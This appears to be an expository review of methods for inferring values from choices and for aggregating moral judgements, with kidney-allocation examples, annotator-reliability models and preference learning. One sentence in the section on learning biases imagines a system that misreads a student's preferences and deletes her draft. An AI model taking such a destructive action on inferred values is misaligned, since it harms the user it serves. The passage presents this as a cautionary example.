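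When data are sparse, assumptions about the population fixed in advance can give better predictions than a distribution learned from the sample. *Simulation-Based Empirical Bayes* (2026) reports a test on a survey in which each person made 16 choices between digital cameras. The task was to predict the last four choices from the earlier ones. When there were few earlier choices to learn from, the fixed assumptions predicted best, and fitting each person separately worked badly. A distribution learned from the sample did best only once there were nine to twelve choices per person. The statistical problem is the same for moral choices, such as who should receive a kidney.

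### Modelling the rules people say they use

A weighted sum can't represent the thresholds that some people described in the kidney interviews, because every extra unit of a feature adds the same amount to the score. Cousins and colleagues designed a model that can learn such thresholds from a person's choices.

Their model works in two stages. It first edits each feature by replacing the number on the screen with a score, which need not rise evenly with that number. For example, a threshold can give one dependent and two dependents the same score. With diminishing returns, going from 5 to 10 extra years of life counts for more than going from 25 to 30. The editing may also depend on one other feature, so that years of life might matter only when a patient has no dependents. The model then combines the edited scores and compares the two patients.

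Cousins and colleagues derived this structure from a few assumptions about how choices should fit together. For example, swapping the patients' positions should not change which one is chosen, and the probabilities of choosing A over B and B over C should determine the probability of choosing A over C. If one also assumes that each feature counts evenly and that the curve linking scores to probabilities is logistic, the result is the ordinary logistic model, which is therefore a special case of theirs.

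They tested the approach on the two kidney studies by Boerstler and colleagues, which had 15 and 40 participants. After removing the repeated pairs and the sessions with failed attention checks, they had about 383 answers per person in the first study and 330 in the second. They fitted a separate model to 70% of each person's answers, predicted the other 30%, and repeated this with 20 different splits. They also simulated five people who followed known rules and made 1,000 choices each.

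| Model | 15 people, four features | 40 people, five features | Five simulated people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage rules | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| Logistic | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Small neural network | 89% | 86% | 87% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |

A decision tree sorts cases with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient has dependents. It predicted real people's choices much worse than the logistic model did, although it might seem a natural way to represent rules. The two-stage model performed as well as the logistic model in the first study and one percentage point better in the second, a gap far smaller than the differences between participants.

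It may not have been possible to predict the real participants' choices much more accurately, since people who change their answers when a pair is repeated are hard for any model to predict. Accuracy of 90% on a mixture of easy and hard pairs could be close to the limit, and two models that explain a person's reasoning differently could both reach it.

For one participant, P4, the two-stage model suggested that the participant cared mainly about dependents and drinking, saw a large difference between zero dependents and one but little between one and two, and considered life gained only when a patient had no dependents. The logistic model also identified dependents and drinking but could not represent the other two patterns. Its accuracy for P4 was 76%, compared with 78% for the two-stage model and 70% for the decision tree. The two-point gap between the logistic and two-stage models is smaller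 than the variation between splits, so P4's answers are only weak evidence for the more detailed description.

The difference would matter much more for patients unlike those in the survey. No patient in these studies had more than two dependents. Suppose a hospital must choose between a patient with four dependents and a patient with one dependent who would gain an extra decade of life. With the weights from the earlier example, the logistic model gives the second patient a 33% chance of being chosen. If the person only cares whether there are any dependents, the dependents cancel out and the chance is 69%. Asking the person about such a pair would show which model is right.

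The simulations are clearer evidence that the method can recover rules, because the researchers knew the rules in advance. One simulated person gave a point for the longer life gained, a point for having any dependents and a point for waiting more than six years, with random noise added. The two-stage model found both thresholds. It was more accurate than the logistic model for four of the five simulated people.

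The exception was the simulated person who only counted the features in each patient's favour. There is a good reason to expect difficulty here, because counting can lead to a circle:

| | Decades of life gained | Dependents | Years waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Patient B | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Patient C | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Patient A beats patient B on life gained and dependents, B beats patient C on life gained and waiting time, and C beats A on dependents and waiting time. Someone who chooses whichever patient is better on more features would choose A over B, B over C and C over A. No model that gives each patient a single score can reproduce these choices, since A's score would have to be higher than itself. Cousins and colleagues acknowledge that real choices sometimes form circles and that their assumptions describe an ideal decision-maker.

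They also raise the question of whether an AI system should copy the process people actually use or an idealised version of it. P4 may treat one dependent and two alike out of conviction. Alternatively, P4 may have been saving effort by the fortieth pair of the day, and would want a system to count every child. The fitted curve is the same in both cases. Cousins and colleagues say the interpretability of their models still needs testing with users, and asking participants whether they endorse the rules would be a good start.

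### Values or biases?

The same answers can come from a person's values or from a bias in how she decides, and P4's threshold is one example. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone cannot separate the two.

They call the process that turns values into behaviour a planner. It includes all of a person's reasoning, biases and mistakes. In symbols, a planner *p* takes a set of values *R* and produces behaviour π, so *p*(*R*) = π. The researcher knows π and wants *R*. But whatever *R* one proposes, there is a planner that fits, namely one that ignores *R* and produces π regardless. Suppose a woman always gives the kidney to the patient with more dependents. All of these explanations predict her choices perfectly:

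| What she values | How she decides |
|---|---|
| Helping patients with dependents | She chooses what serves her values |
| Helping patients without dependents | She always chooses the opposite of what serves her values |
| Nothing | She picks the patient with more dependents automatically |
| Giving exactly the answers she gives | She chooses what serves her values |

Only the first is believable, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data, isn't enough to reject the others. Scientists often rely on this principle. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce an explanation.

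The last two explanations are among the simplest. Each needs only a description of her behaviour and a few extra lines of code. The second is about as simple as the first, because reversing the values and then reversing the decision takes very little code. A realistic explanation would probably be longer than either of these, because it must specify which biases she has and how strong each one is. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last claim informally and present it as a conjecture. They accept that someone could invent a programming language in which the right explanation is the shortest, but nobody knows how to pick that language without already knowing the right explanation.

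Collecting more data would not help, because the proof already assumes the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. Rescaling the weights, as in the example of the decade and the dependent, is a less serious problem. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that it leaves the order of a person's preferences unchanged, whereas confusing values with biases can reverse that order.

In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand and decides to call his bet. She may want to win money and have worked out that he probably has weaker cards. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the one hand that beats hers. In this situation the two sets of values are exact opposites, but both lead her to call.

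Researchers who elicit ethical judgements do ask people directly, but asking Alice what she wants doesn't remove the need for assumptions about her, because her reply is also behaviour. It is evidence of her values only if she is sincere and knows what she values, and Armstrong and Mindermann note that people's assessments of their own values vary with things as trivial as the order of the questions. Her reply can still be useful, because it is far more reasonable to assume that people usually try to answer truthfully than that they systematically say the opposite of what they think. But no set of answers can establish that assumption without already relying on some assumption of the same kind.

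### Modelling particular biases

Evans and colleagues show how much one can infer with assumptions of this kind by modelling people who hold false beliefs or give in to temptation. They represent temptation as hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of a reward *d* steps in the future by 1 + *kd*, where *k* measures impatience. A person who discounts like this may plan to eat at a vegetarian café but then stop at a doughnut shop on the way, because the doughnuts become more attractive as they get closer.

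In the main example, a person goes out to eat three times, choosing the doughnut shop twice and the café once. On the café trip, the person takes a longer route that avoids passing the doughnut shop, which makes sense for someone who prefers the café and expects to be tempted. The model gave a 59% probability that the person preferred the café, although counting choices would suggest a preference for doughnuts. A version of the model without temptation inferred a preference for doughnuts and could account for the café trip only as noise.

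Evans and colleagues compared this result with the opinions of 50 people who saw the same three trips. Of these, 54% thought the person preferred the café. Evans and colleagues present this as support for the model, but with 50 people the usual 95% margin is about 14 points either way (they give 7), so the figure is compatible with an even split. Better support comes from another experiment, in which 120 people learned that someone had previously gone to the café and then rated explanations for the new trip. Depending on the route, they gave the highest rating to the explanation that the person had given in to temptation or that the person had avoided it.

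This is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility result, because Evans and colleagues make assumptions about how the person chooses that the result leaves open. In their formula, the person is more likely to choose better options, given her beliefs and discounting, which excludes someone who reliably does the opposite of what she wants. They allow only a short list of biases, and limit how strong each can be. They also assume that the person's tastes stay the same across the three trips. The estimate also depends on how much noise they expect, and rises above 59% if they assume that very random behaviour is unlikely.

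Using human opinion as the standard for testing such models is a further assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann reply, in effect, that people agree about one another's preferences because they share beliefs about what behaviour is reasonable. They call these beliefs normative assumptions, and say that nobody could derive them from observation alone. Evans and colleagues themselves hope for an alternative test.

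A model that considers only a short list of biases can infer the wrong values if the person's true bias isn't on the list. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline because they underestimated the work. A model whose only bias is impatience might conclude that the student enjoys writing late at night, and a system acting on that conclusion might delete the draft so the student could enjoy writing it again.

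Shah and colleagues therefore tried to learn people's biases from data. They still had to assume that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks, and either that the person is close to rational or that the researcher already knows what the person wants in some of the tasks. In simulated navigation problems, learning the bias produced better estimates than assuming the wrong one. But the neural network that imitated the person's planning was imprecise, and this lost more accuracy than learning the bias gained. They concluded that, for the foreseeable future, researchers will need to combine flexible learning with what they already know about human biases.

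The same approach works for some biases in a kidney survey. Suppose the woman with weights of 0.8 and 0.5 also tends to choose the patient on the left of the screen, which adds 0.3 to that patient's score. She will choose the patient with the extra decade 65% of the time when that patient is on the left and 50% of the time when that patient is on the right. If the survey shuffles the positions, the model can estimate this effect and remove it, which brings the probability that she chooses that patient back to 57%.

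The data show that position affects her answers, but not that the effect is a bias, since she would make the same choices if she believed that patients on the left deserved kidneys. Researchers remove the effect because nobody believes that. Removing it still relies on a normative assumption, which is easy to overlook here because it is so safe.

Other corrections are much less safe. Suppose her answers imply that being obese lowers a patient's score by 0.6. She may believe that obese patients benefit less from a transplant, or that they are responsible for their condition, or she may dislike them and be ashamed of it. Removing the weight would correct a prejudice in the last case but overrule a belief or a moral view in the others. The weight is −0.6 in all three cases, so researchers could tell her about it and ask whether she wants a system acting for her to use it. If she says no, they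 should remove it, on the assumption that what she endorses on reflection is a better guide to her values than her original answers.

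## Estimating reliability from agreement, and the problem of dissent

Researchers usually collect answers from many people, some of whom are more careful or better informed than others. They have no answer key to show whose answers deserve more weight, but they can estimate each person's reliability from how often that person agrees with everyone else. This works well when people judge by the same standard and differ only in how many mistakes they make. But when some people hold a different moral view, this method counts their disagreement as error.

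### What a majority vote assumes

Suppose for now that there is a right answer to whether an act is wrong, and that each person has a 60% chance of giving it. The majority of five people will then be right 68% of the time, and the majority of 101 people about 98% of the time. These figures assume that people make their mistakes independently. If all 101 took their opinion from the same newspaper column, the majority would be right only 60% of the time, the same as one person.

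A majority vote also counts everyone's answer equally. Paun, Carpenter and colleagues (2018) point out in *Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation* that this assumes annotators are equally expert, which studies have repeatedly found to be false.

Bayes' rule shows how much differences in reliability matter. Suppose one person, who is right 90% of the time, says that an act is wrong, and two others, who are each right 60% of the time, say that it is acceptable. If the act is wrong, these three answers have probability 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144. If it is acceptable, they have probability 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. So if both possibilities seemed equally likely beforehand, the odds are now 4 to 1 that the act is wrong, even though most of the people said it was acceptable.

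Taking logarithms turns this multiplication into a weighted vote. Someone who is right with probability *p* gets a weight of

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

The weight is 2.2 for someone who is right 90% of the time and 0.4 for someone who is right 60% of the time, so it takes six of the less reliable people to outvote the more reliable one. Someone who is right half the time has a weight of zero, and someone who is right less often has a negative weight, because their answer is evidence for the opposite one.

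The proportion of acts in the survey that are wrong also matters. If it is only one in five, the prior odds of 1 to 4 exactly cancel the evidence from these three people.

### Learning error rates without an answer key

To use these weights, researchers need to know how often each person is right. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene proposed a way to estimate this from the answers themselves. According to *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019), they wanted to work out patients' true responses from conflicting records.

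Their model gives each case a hidden label, such as "wrong" or "acceptable", and treats that label as the correct answer. It also gives each rater an error table, because people can make one kind of mistake more often than another. A strict rater's table might look like this:

| | Rater says "wrong" | Rater says "acceptable" |
|---|---|---|
| The act is wrong | 95% | 5% |
| The act is acceptable | 40% | 60% |

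When this rater says "wrong", the odds that the act is wrong rise by a factor of 0.95 / 0.40, or about 2.4. When she says "acceptable", the odds that it is acceptable rise by a factor of 0.60 / 0.05, or 12. A single figure for her accuracy would not show this difference.

The model combines everyone's answers to a case with the formula

P(label *k*) ∝ π(*k*) × θ₁(*k*, *a*₁) × θ₂(*k*, *a*₂) × …

Here π(*k*) is the share of all cases with label *k*, and θ₁(*k*, *a*₁) is the entry in the first rater's table for giving answer *a*₁ when the label is *k*. Multiplying the entries assumes that the raters' answers are independent of one another given the label.

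Researchers start with neither the labels nor the error tables, so they estimate each from the other. They first treat the majority's answers as the labels and count how often each rater departs from them. They use these error rates to recalculate the probability of each label, then use the new probabilities to recalculate the error rates, and repeat until the figures stop changing.

For example, suppose Priya, Sam and Tess each judge the same 100 acts, half of which are wrong. All three agree on 44 acts. Tess alone dissents on 30, Sam on 14 and Priya on 12. For simplicity, assume that each of them calls wrong acts acceptable as often as they call acceptable acts wrong.

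| Estimated share of right answers | Priya | Sam | Tess |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the majority's answers as labels | 88% | 86% | 70% |
| After one recalculation | 86% | 84% | 63% |
| When the figures stop changing | 90% | 80% | 60% |

Under the initial estimates, Priya has a 34% chance of being right when she disagrees with both of the others. Under the final estimates her chance is 60%, so the model's answer matches hers rather than the majority's on all 12 of those acts. Tess's judgements rarely add much evidence to Sam's, while Priya's agreement with Sam on most of the other acts raises her estimated reliability.

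Paun and colleagues compared six models of this kind with majority voting on four language tasks for which experts had supplied answers. On one task, players of an online game labelled how phrases in a text referred to things. The Dawid-Skene model got 94% right and majority voting got 88%. On another, which asked whether one sentence follows from another, the scores were 92% and 90%. There was no real difference on the other two tasks. One would expect this on one of them, because all the annotators were very accurate.

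The error tables also showed which players weren't trying. One chose the most common category at least 92% of the time, whatever the right answer was. Such a player can often match the experts, since that category is frequently correct. But the choice is about equally likely under every label, so it has almost no influence on the model's estimates. In a moral survey, someone who calls every act acceptable would have no influence, however many of the acts were acceptable.

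The alternating method has no general guarantee of finding the right answer. Dawid and Skene didn't establish when their procedure would converge or when the data would determine a unique solution, according to *Crowdsourcing via Annotator Co-occurrence Imputation and Provable Symmetric Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2021). Later researchers proved such results for special cases, including when each rater has a single error rate.

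A rater may also look unreliable because she happened to get the hardest cases. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes a model called GLAD that allows for this by making the probability of a right answer

1 / (1 + e^−αβ),

where α is the rater's ability and β is how easy the case is. A rater with an ability of 2 is right 88% of the time when β is 1, but only 55% of the time when it is 0.1. This is an improvement for questions that have answers. On a moral question that splits people evenly, however, GLAD would conclude that the case is hard, even if everyone found it easy and half of them were firmly on each side.

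### Competence in a culture

Anthropologists face a similar problem when they ask people about their culture's beliefs without knowing the answers. In 1986 Kimball Romney, Susan Weller and William Batchelder proposed cultural consensus theory, which estimates how well each person knows those beliefs using only how much people's answers agree.

The theory assumes that a person knows the answer with probability *D*, called their competence, and otherwise guesses. On yes-or-no questions without a bias towards either answer, two people's rate of agreement then satisfies

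2 × agreement − 1 = *D*₁ × *D*₂.

Priya and Sam agree on 74 of their 100 acts, Priya and Tess on 58, and Sam and Tess on 56. The left-hand side is therefore 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12 for the three pairs. Multiplying the two figures that involve Priya and dividing by the one that doesn't gives 0.48 × 0.16 / 0.12 = 0.64, which is the square of her competence, so her competence is 0.8. She guesses the other 20% of the time and is right in half of those cases, so she is right 90% of the time overall. The same calculation gives 80% for Sam and 60% for Tess, as before.

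The two methods differ mainly in what they were designed to find. Dawid and Skene wanted facts about patients. In cultural consensus theory, the correct answers are whatever the group believes, so a competent person is one who knows the group's beliefs, even if those beliefs are false. The theory therefore suits researchers who want to learn a community's moral code, but a high competence score is not evidence of good moral judgement.

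Agreement alone can't show that people are usually right. If Priya, Sam and Tess were right only 10%, 20% and 40% of the time, they would agree with one another exactly as often as if they were right 90%, 80% and 60% of the time. Paun and colleagues resolved this ambiguity by checking a few cases against the experts' answers. Moral questions have no such answers to check against, so researchers have to assume that people are right more often than not.

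Cultural consensus theory includes a check on whether the group shares one set of beliefs. Researchers look for patterns of agreement that a single answer key can't explain. By a common rule of thumb, the main pattern should be at least three times as strong as the next, measured by the eigenvalues of the table of agreement between people.

### Two applications to moral data

In *Beyond Human Judgment*, Skorski and Landowska (2025) applied a version of the Dawid-Skene model to more than 250,000 annotations from nearly 700 people. The annotators read tweets, Reddit comments and passages from news articles, and marked whether each text expressed a concern with care, fairness, loyalty, authority or sanctity. They were judging what a text expressed rather than whether an act is right. They often disagreed, and on the news passages two people gave the same answer about care only around two times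 in three.

Skorski and Landowska then added three language models, one at a time, as extra annotators. They estimated these average error rates:

| | Misses a concern that is present | Marks a concern that is absent |
|---|---|---|
| People | 52.7% | 10.1% |
| Language models | 19.4% | 16.1% |

They concluded that the language models typically rank among the top 25% of annotators and that people systematically miss moral content.

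However, "present" here means present according to labels that the statistical model inferred from the annotations. At the average error rates for people, one person marking a concern multiplies the odds that it is present by 0.473 / 0.101, or about 4.7, and one person not marking it multiplies them by 0.527 / 0.899, or about 0.59. One person marking the concern therefore outweighs two who don't, before allowing for how rare the concern is. Under a majority vote, the concern would instead count as absent and the one person who marked it as mistaken. An annotator with a strict idea of what counts as expressing care may therefore look inattentive when compared with the model's labels but accurate when compared with the majority's.

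The comparison may also favour the language models, because their answers helped to determine the labels used to score them. The news passages had only about 1.3 human annotations each, so a language model was often one of just two annotators. Skorski and Landowska asked an independent expert to review some posts where a language model had marked much more than people had, and the expert usually sided with the language model. This evidence is useful, but it comes from one person reviewing posts chosen because people had marked so little.

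Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning*, pooled judgements about whether conduct was acceptable. They used a language model to write neutral summaries of 42,501 dilemmas from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Several language models then scored each dilemma from 0 to 1 for acceptability under five approaches to ethics: justice, virtue, deontology (duties and rules), utilitarianism and common sense.

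The researchers adapted the alternating method to these scores. Each dilemma has a hidden label, acceptable or unacceptable, under each approach. Each language model has an average score and a spread for each label, instead of an error table. GPT-4o mini averaged 0.66 on dilemmas labelled acceptable and 0.42 on the others. Llama 2 13B, an older model, averaged 0.53 and 0.40. Its scores had less influence because these averages were closer together and its spread on acceptable dilemmas was slightly larger.

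To test their method, Yuan and colleagues added a fake model that gave every dilemma a random score of 0 or 1. When they simply averaged the scores, the result matched the fake model more closely than any real model, because the fake model's extreme scores pulled the average up or down. Their method gave the fake model very little weight. This shows the method can resist random noise, but a source with a consistent and unusual view would be a harder test.

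They also retrained Llama 2's internal representations of the words "deontology" and "utilitarianism" to match the consensus. On deontology, its agreement with the group rose from 38 to 59 on the F1 scale, which runs from 0 to 100 and penalises both missed positives and false positives. The gain was only 6 points when they added a fifth language model to the group, and in a group of only Llama models, the retrained model agreed less with the group than it had before.

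Yuan and colleagues say they are looking for coherence rather than moral truth, but they suggest that a large improvement after retraining is a sign that the consensus contains coherent moral knowledge. I think this claims too much, because a language model can learn to match any consistent pattern, including a consistent prejudice. Language models trained on similar text may also agree because they share mistakes.

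### When the minority isn't mistaken

Suppose 100 people judge 100 acts. They all agree on 80 of the acts. On the other 20, a group of 70 holds one view and a group of 30 holds the opposite view. Everyone is equally careful and, 95% of the time, gives the answer they believe.

A model with one answer key will treat the views of the 70 as correct and estimate that people in the larger group are right 95% of the time and people in the smaller group 77%. With log-odds weights, each person in the larger group counts for 2.9 and each person in the smaller group for 1.2. The smaller group makes up 30% of the people but, because it disagreed, has only 15% of the total weight on the disputed acts.

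The model will also be almost certain about those 20 acts, because it treats the answers as independent evidence about a single hidden label. The odds in favour of the larger group's view are far more than a trillion to one, even though a 70–30 split leaves the question open.

The distortion is even worse if the survey contains only the disputed acts. People in the smaller group then match the answer key 5% of the time, and their weight becomes −2.9, so when they say that an act is wrong, the model counts this as strong evidence that the act is acceptable.

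The check in cultural consensus theory doesn't reliably prevent this. In the survey of 100 acts, the main pattern of agreement is about five times as strong as the second, so the survey comfortably passes. If the groups disagreed about half of the acts, the ratio would be about 2.3 and the survey would fail. The check is therefore more likely to miss a minority that shares most of the majority's views but dissents on a few important questions.

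Sincerely disagreeing with the majority is not in itself a mistake unless the target is moral truth, and even then the majority may be wrong. In a society where most people accepted slavery, a model that estimates reliability from agreement would have scored opponents of slavery as unreliable.

Yuan and colleagues try to distinguish an alternative but plausible view from poor performance, which they describe as systematic divergence that probably comes from misunderstanding a concept. But someone with a principled objection will also diverge systematically, so the pattern of answers alone isn't enough to identify a misunderstanding.

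### Allowing more than one answer key

A natural response is to give the model several answer keys and estimate which one each person is using. Royce Anders and William Batchelder extended cultural consensus theory this way in 2012. In the example, a model with two keys would estimate that everyone is right 95% of the time by their own group's standard. It could still identify someone who answers at random, since neither key would predict that person's answers.

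The number of keys is hard to choose. With one key per person, nobody would count as unreliable, because every careless answer would become part of that person's own standard. Researchers can limit this problem by fitting the model to some of the answers and testing how well it predicts the rest. Adding a second key should improve those predictions if it reflects a real moral view, but not if it only fits noise.

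People also have to judge enough of the same cases for researchers to see who agrees with whom. *Learning Moral Diversity* (Ren, Mitchell and Roughan, 2026) found too little overlap in the collection of tweets that Skorski and Landowska also used. The 23 annotators fell into separate clusters, and some groups had no tweets in common. A difference between two such groups could come from their values or from the tweets they saw.

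Ren and colleagues therefore modelled each annotator directly, without first looking for groups. They started with BERT, a language model often used to classify texts, and added a layer with separate parameters for each annotator. The simplest version has three numbers per person, which raise or lower the predicted probability that the person will mark a moral concern as upheld, violated or absent. A larger version learns separately for each annotator how to predict a label from a tweet's features. They tested how well each version predicted individual annotators' labels on new tweets.

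| Concern | No annotator layer | Three numbers per annotator | Full layer | Gain from the full layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purity | 56.3 | 62.7 | 72.9 | 16.6 |
| Authority | 57.3 | 64.6 | 71.3 | 14.0 |
| Loyalty | 62.1 | 64.3 | 70.0 | 7.9 |
| Care | 67.4 | 70.2 | 75.1 | 7.7 |
| Fairness | 69.7 | 71.1 | 74.9 | 5.2 |
| Average | 62.6 | 66.8 | 72.8 | 10.2 |

The improvement in F1 score was largest for authority and purity, on which annotators had agreed less than on care and fairness.

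Much of the disagreement was predictable, so it wasn't just random error. Ren and colleagues interpret it as a difference in moral perspective, but an annotator who misread the instructions would also be predictable. When the researchers replaced the three learned numbers with a simple measure of how often each annotator used each label, the model did about equally well. Some of the gain may therefore come from habits, such as a reluctance to mark anything as moral. The researchers couldn't check their interpretation against the annotators' politics or values because they had no information about them.

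The full layer was also worse at producing a single answer. When Ren and colleagues averaged its predictions for all 23 annotators, the average matched the combined human labels less closely than a model trained on those labels did. They suggest this was because the average included predictions of how annotators would judge kinds of tweets those annotators had never seen. A hospital that adopted such a model would still need a way to turn many predicted opinions into one decision.

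### Checking people against themselves

Researchers can also measure carelessness by repeating questions, without comparing people to one another. The table continues the example of the 70 and the 30, and assumes that the larger group considers half of the acts to be wrong.

| Person | Matches the single answer key | Gives the same answer twice |
|---|---|---|
| One of the 70 | 95% | 90.5% |
| One of the 30 | 77% | 90.5% |
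| Someone who clicks at random | 50% | 50% |
| Someone who always clicks "acceptable" | 50% | 100% |
| One of the 70 who has mixed up the two buttons | 5% | 90.5% |

Repeating 20 of the questions would be enough to tell a dissenter from someone who clicks at random. A dissenter has about a 99% chance of giving the same answer both times to at least 15 of them, compared with about 2% for the random clicker. Repeats don't identify someone who always clicks "acceptable" or who has mixed up the buttons. To identify these people, researchers need questions with obvious answers, or an interviewer who asks for reasons.

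*D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) used questions with obvious answers to screen participants in a survey of 4,309 people from 21 countries. Each participant rated how offensive 40 online comments were, along with five control comments that were undeniably harmless. The researchers removed anyone who failed on even one of the five and kept everyone else, however unusual their other ratings were. Participants also filled in a questionnaire about their moral values, because the researchers argue that disagreement about offensiveness reflects values and culture. Screening people with control questions is better than removing those who disagree with the majority. But someone who clicked "not offensive" for every comment would have passed, because that was the right answer to all five control questions. Including a few comments that everybody finds offensive would solve this problem.

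Even dropping answers from participants who didn't understand a comment can affect groups unequally. On average, participants in North America, Western Europe and Oceania said they didn't understand about 6% of the comments, compared with 2% in sub-Saharan Africa and in the region that included China. The researchers left these answers out of their later analyses.

A consistency check works best for finding people who aren't trying. Weighting everyone's judgements by consistency would favour the views that are easiest to apply. Someone who cares only about waiting time can choose between kidney patients more consistently than someone who weighs five considerations, but that doesn't make waiting time alone a better guide for the hospital.

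### Disagreement hidden inside a preference model

Developers of chatbots often skip these steps and fit one Bradley–Terry model to everybody's choices, as if they all came from a single person. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows how disagreement between people affects such a model. It uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but isn't available to the model, such as who is answering, which instructions they received or what mood they are in.

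They prove that, with unlimited data and equally frequent comparisons between all pairs of options, the model ranks options by their average win rate, which is the probability that an option beats another, averaged over all the options. This gives the same ranking as the Borda count, a voting rule in which each voter gives an option one point for each option they rank below it.

Suppose a hospital is considering three policies for allocating kidneys. Of the people it asks, 55% rank them A, B, C and 45% rank them B, C, A.

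| Policy | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| B | 45% | – | 100% | 72.5% |
| C | 45% | 0% | – | 22.5% |

The model ranks B first, although a majority prefers A to B and a majority prefers A to C. The fitted scores imply that 63% of people would choose B over A, but only 45% do.

B is still a defensible choice, because nobody ranks it last, whereas 45% of people think A is the worst policy. But B wins only because C was on the list. If the hospital had asked about A and B alone, A would have won by 55% to 45%. Developers who add a weak option to the comparisons can therefore change which of the strong ones comes first, probably without noticing.

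People can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If the 55% who favour A pretend to rank the policies A, C, B, the average win rates become 55% for A, 50% for C and 45% for B, and A wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that annotators could influence a chatbot in the same way.

Comparisons also leave out how much people care. In another example from the paper, a chatbot advises students applying to college, and most of its users have wealthy parents. These wealthier students would rather not read about grants for low-income students, but the information could decide whether a poorer student can afford to go. If seeing it costs 80% of users 1 point of benefit each and gives the other 20% a gain of 20 points each, the average effect is a gain of 3.2 points, but the comparisons go 80–20 against showing it. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking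 by average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. Preference learning does recover it if the hidden differences affect every option in the same random way, but moral disagreements rarely meet that condition.

As a remedy, they propose estimating a distribution of scores for each option instead of a single score. They tested this on a dataset in which annotators had chosen the more helpful chatbot response in half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. The model wasn't told which instruction applied. In one version, the features of the responses accounted for 89% of the variation in scores with only the helpfulness data and 77% with only the harmlessness data. The figure fell to 53% with both, which correctly indicated that the model was missing information.

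They also tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a harmful response out of a chatbot. A standard model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful response for 25% of these prompts. The best distributional model did so for only 13% when the researchers made it cautious by judging each response on the low end of its distribution. Without this rule, it preferred the harmful response for 32%, more than the standard model, so the spread of scores was useful only because the researchers had a sensible rule for acting on it.

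### Reporting the split, voting or abstaining

Researchers who find a real disagreement can report it. Saying that 55% of people rank three policies in the order A, B, C and 45% rank them B, C, A preserves information that a single score would lose. Researchers should report whole rankings where they can, because percentages for each pair of policies don't show which opinions go together. An average and a spread can also mislead, since two opposed groups may produce the same figures as one group of unsure people.

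But the hospital still has to give the kidney to someone. It could hold a vote, which would let people see the rule and object to it. The choice of rule matters because a majority vote between pairs of policies selects A, while the Borda count selects B. It also matters how often the same people lose. If the group of 70 and the group of 30 vote together on each of their 20 disputed acts, the 70 will win every time. Following the judgement of one randomly chosen person on each act would give the 30 their way about six times in 20, although many people would object to settling moral questions by chance.

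An AI system could also abstain when people disagree, and pass the decision to a human. This is a good option when a delay would do little harm. But if a kidney will soon be unusable, waiting too long means that neither patient gets it, which both groups would presumably reject.

A split in people's answers, after removing people who fail the checks for carelessness, is a good reason for a system to abstain. It is a better guide than the confidence of a model that assumes each case has one right answer. Paun and colleagues found that setting aside the cases their models were least sure about improved accuracy on the rest, but those cases did have right answers. In the example with 100 people, the model is almost certain about all 20 disputed acts and would never abstain on them.

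## Weighting people by competence, expertise and endorsement

Someone who disagrees with most other people may be careless or may hold a different moral view, and measuring agreement doesn't show which. Researchers who want to give some judgements more weight need other grounds, such as what a person knows, how she reasons or whether other people come to endorse her view. But choosing whose answers count risks deciding the moral question in advance.

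### Rawls's competent judges

The philosopher John Rawls tried to avoid this in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951). He began by describing a competent moral judge. She needs only ordinary intelligence, but she must know the facts of the case and what an average person knows about the world. She must be reasonable, meaning she follows evidence, looks for reasons on both sides, is willing to reconsider and watches for her own prejudices. She also needs sympathetic knowledge of the interests in conflict, gained either from experience or by imagining what an interest means to the people who have it. She must appraise each interest as carefully as if it were her own.

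A competent judge can judge badly when she is frightened or has something to gain, so Rawls set separate conditions for a considered judgement. The judge must know the facts, have no personal stake, feel certain of her verdict and have given everyone concerned a chance to speak. The conflict must be real, and preferably familiar and fairly easy to decide, and other competent judges must have decided similar cases the same way. She may use a common-sense rule such as keeping promises, but she must not have reached her verdict by deliberately applying an ethical theory.

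Rawls deliberately left moral conclusions out of these conditions. He was looking for principles that would reproduce the considered judgements of competent judges, and he wanted to treat a good match as a reason to accept the principles. If a hospital defined a competent judge as someone who puts the sickest patients first, it would learn nothing from finding that all its competent judges did so. The test would also be circular if the judges derived their verdicts from the principle being tested. Rawls therefore chose traits that help people find things out in any field, and contrasted them with ideologies that reserve moral knowledge for one race or class.

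Rawls's tests of intelligence, knowledge and reasonableness are largely neutral between moral views. A researcher can check whether someone understands a case about who should get a kidney, and can argue for either patient, without looking at which patient she chose. The test of sympathetic knowledge is less neutral. Rawls asks the judge to decide what would be just if every interest were as thoroughly her own as it is somebody else's. Someone who thinks that a murderer's interests matter less has a moral objection to that instruction, and must set her view aside to qualify. Imagining every interest as one's own already favours impartial conclusions, even if a judge could appraise an interest carefully and still give it little weight. Rawls's proposed principles of justice also begin with the presumption that every claim deserves satisfaction. He mentions only human interests, so a person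 who has never thought about animals could count as competent.

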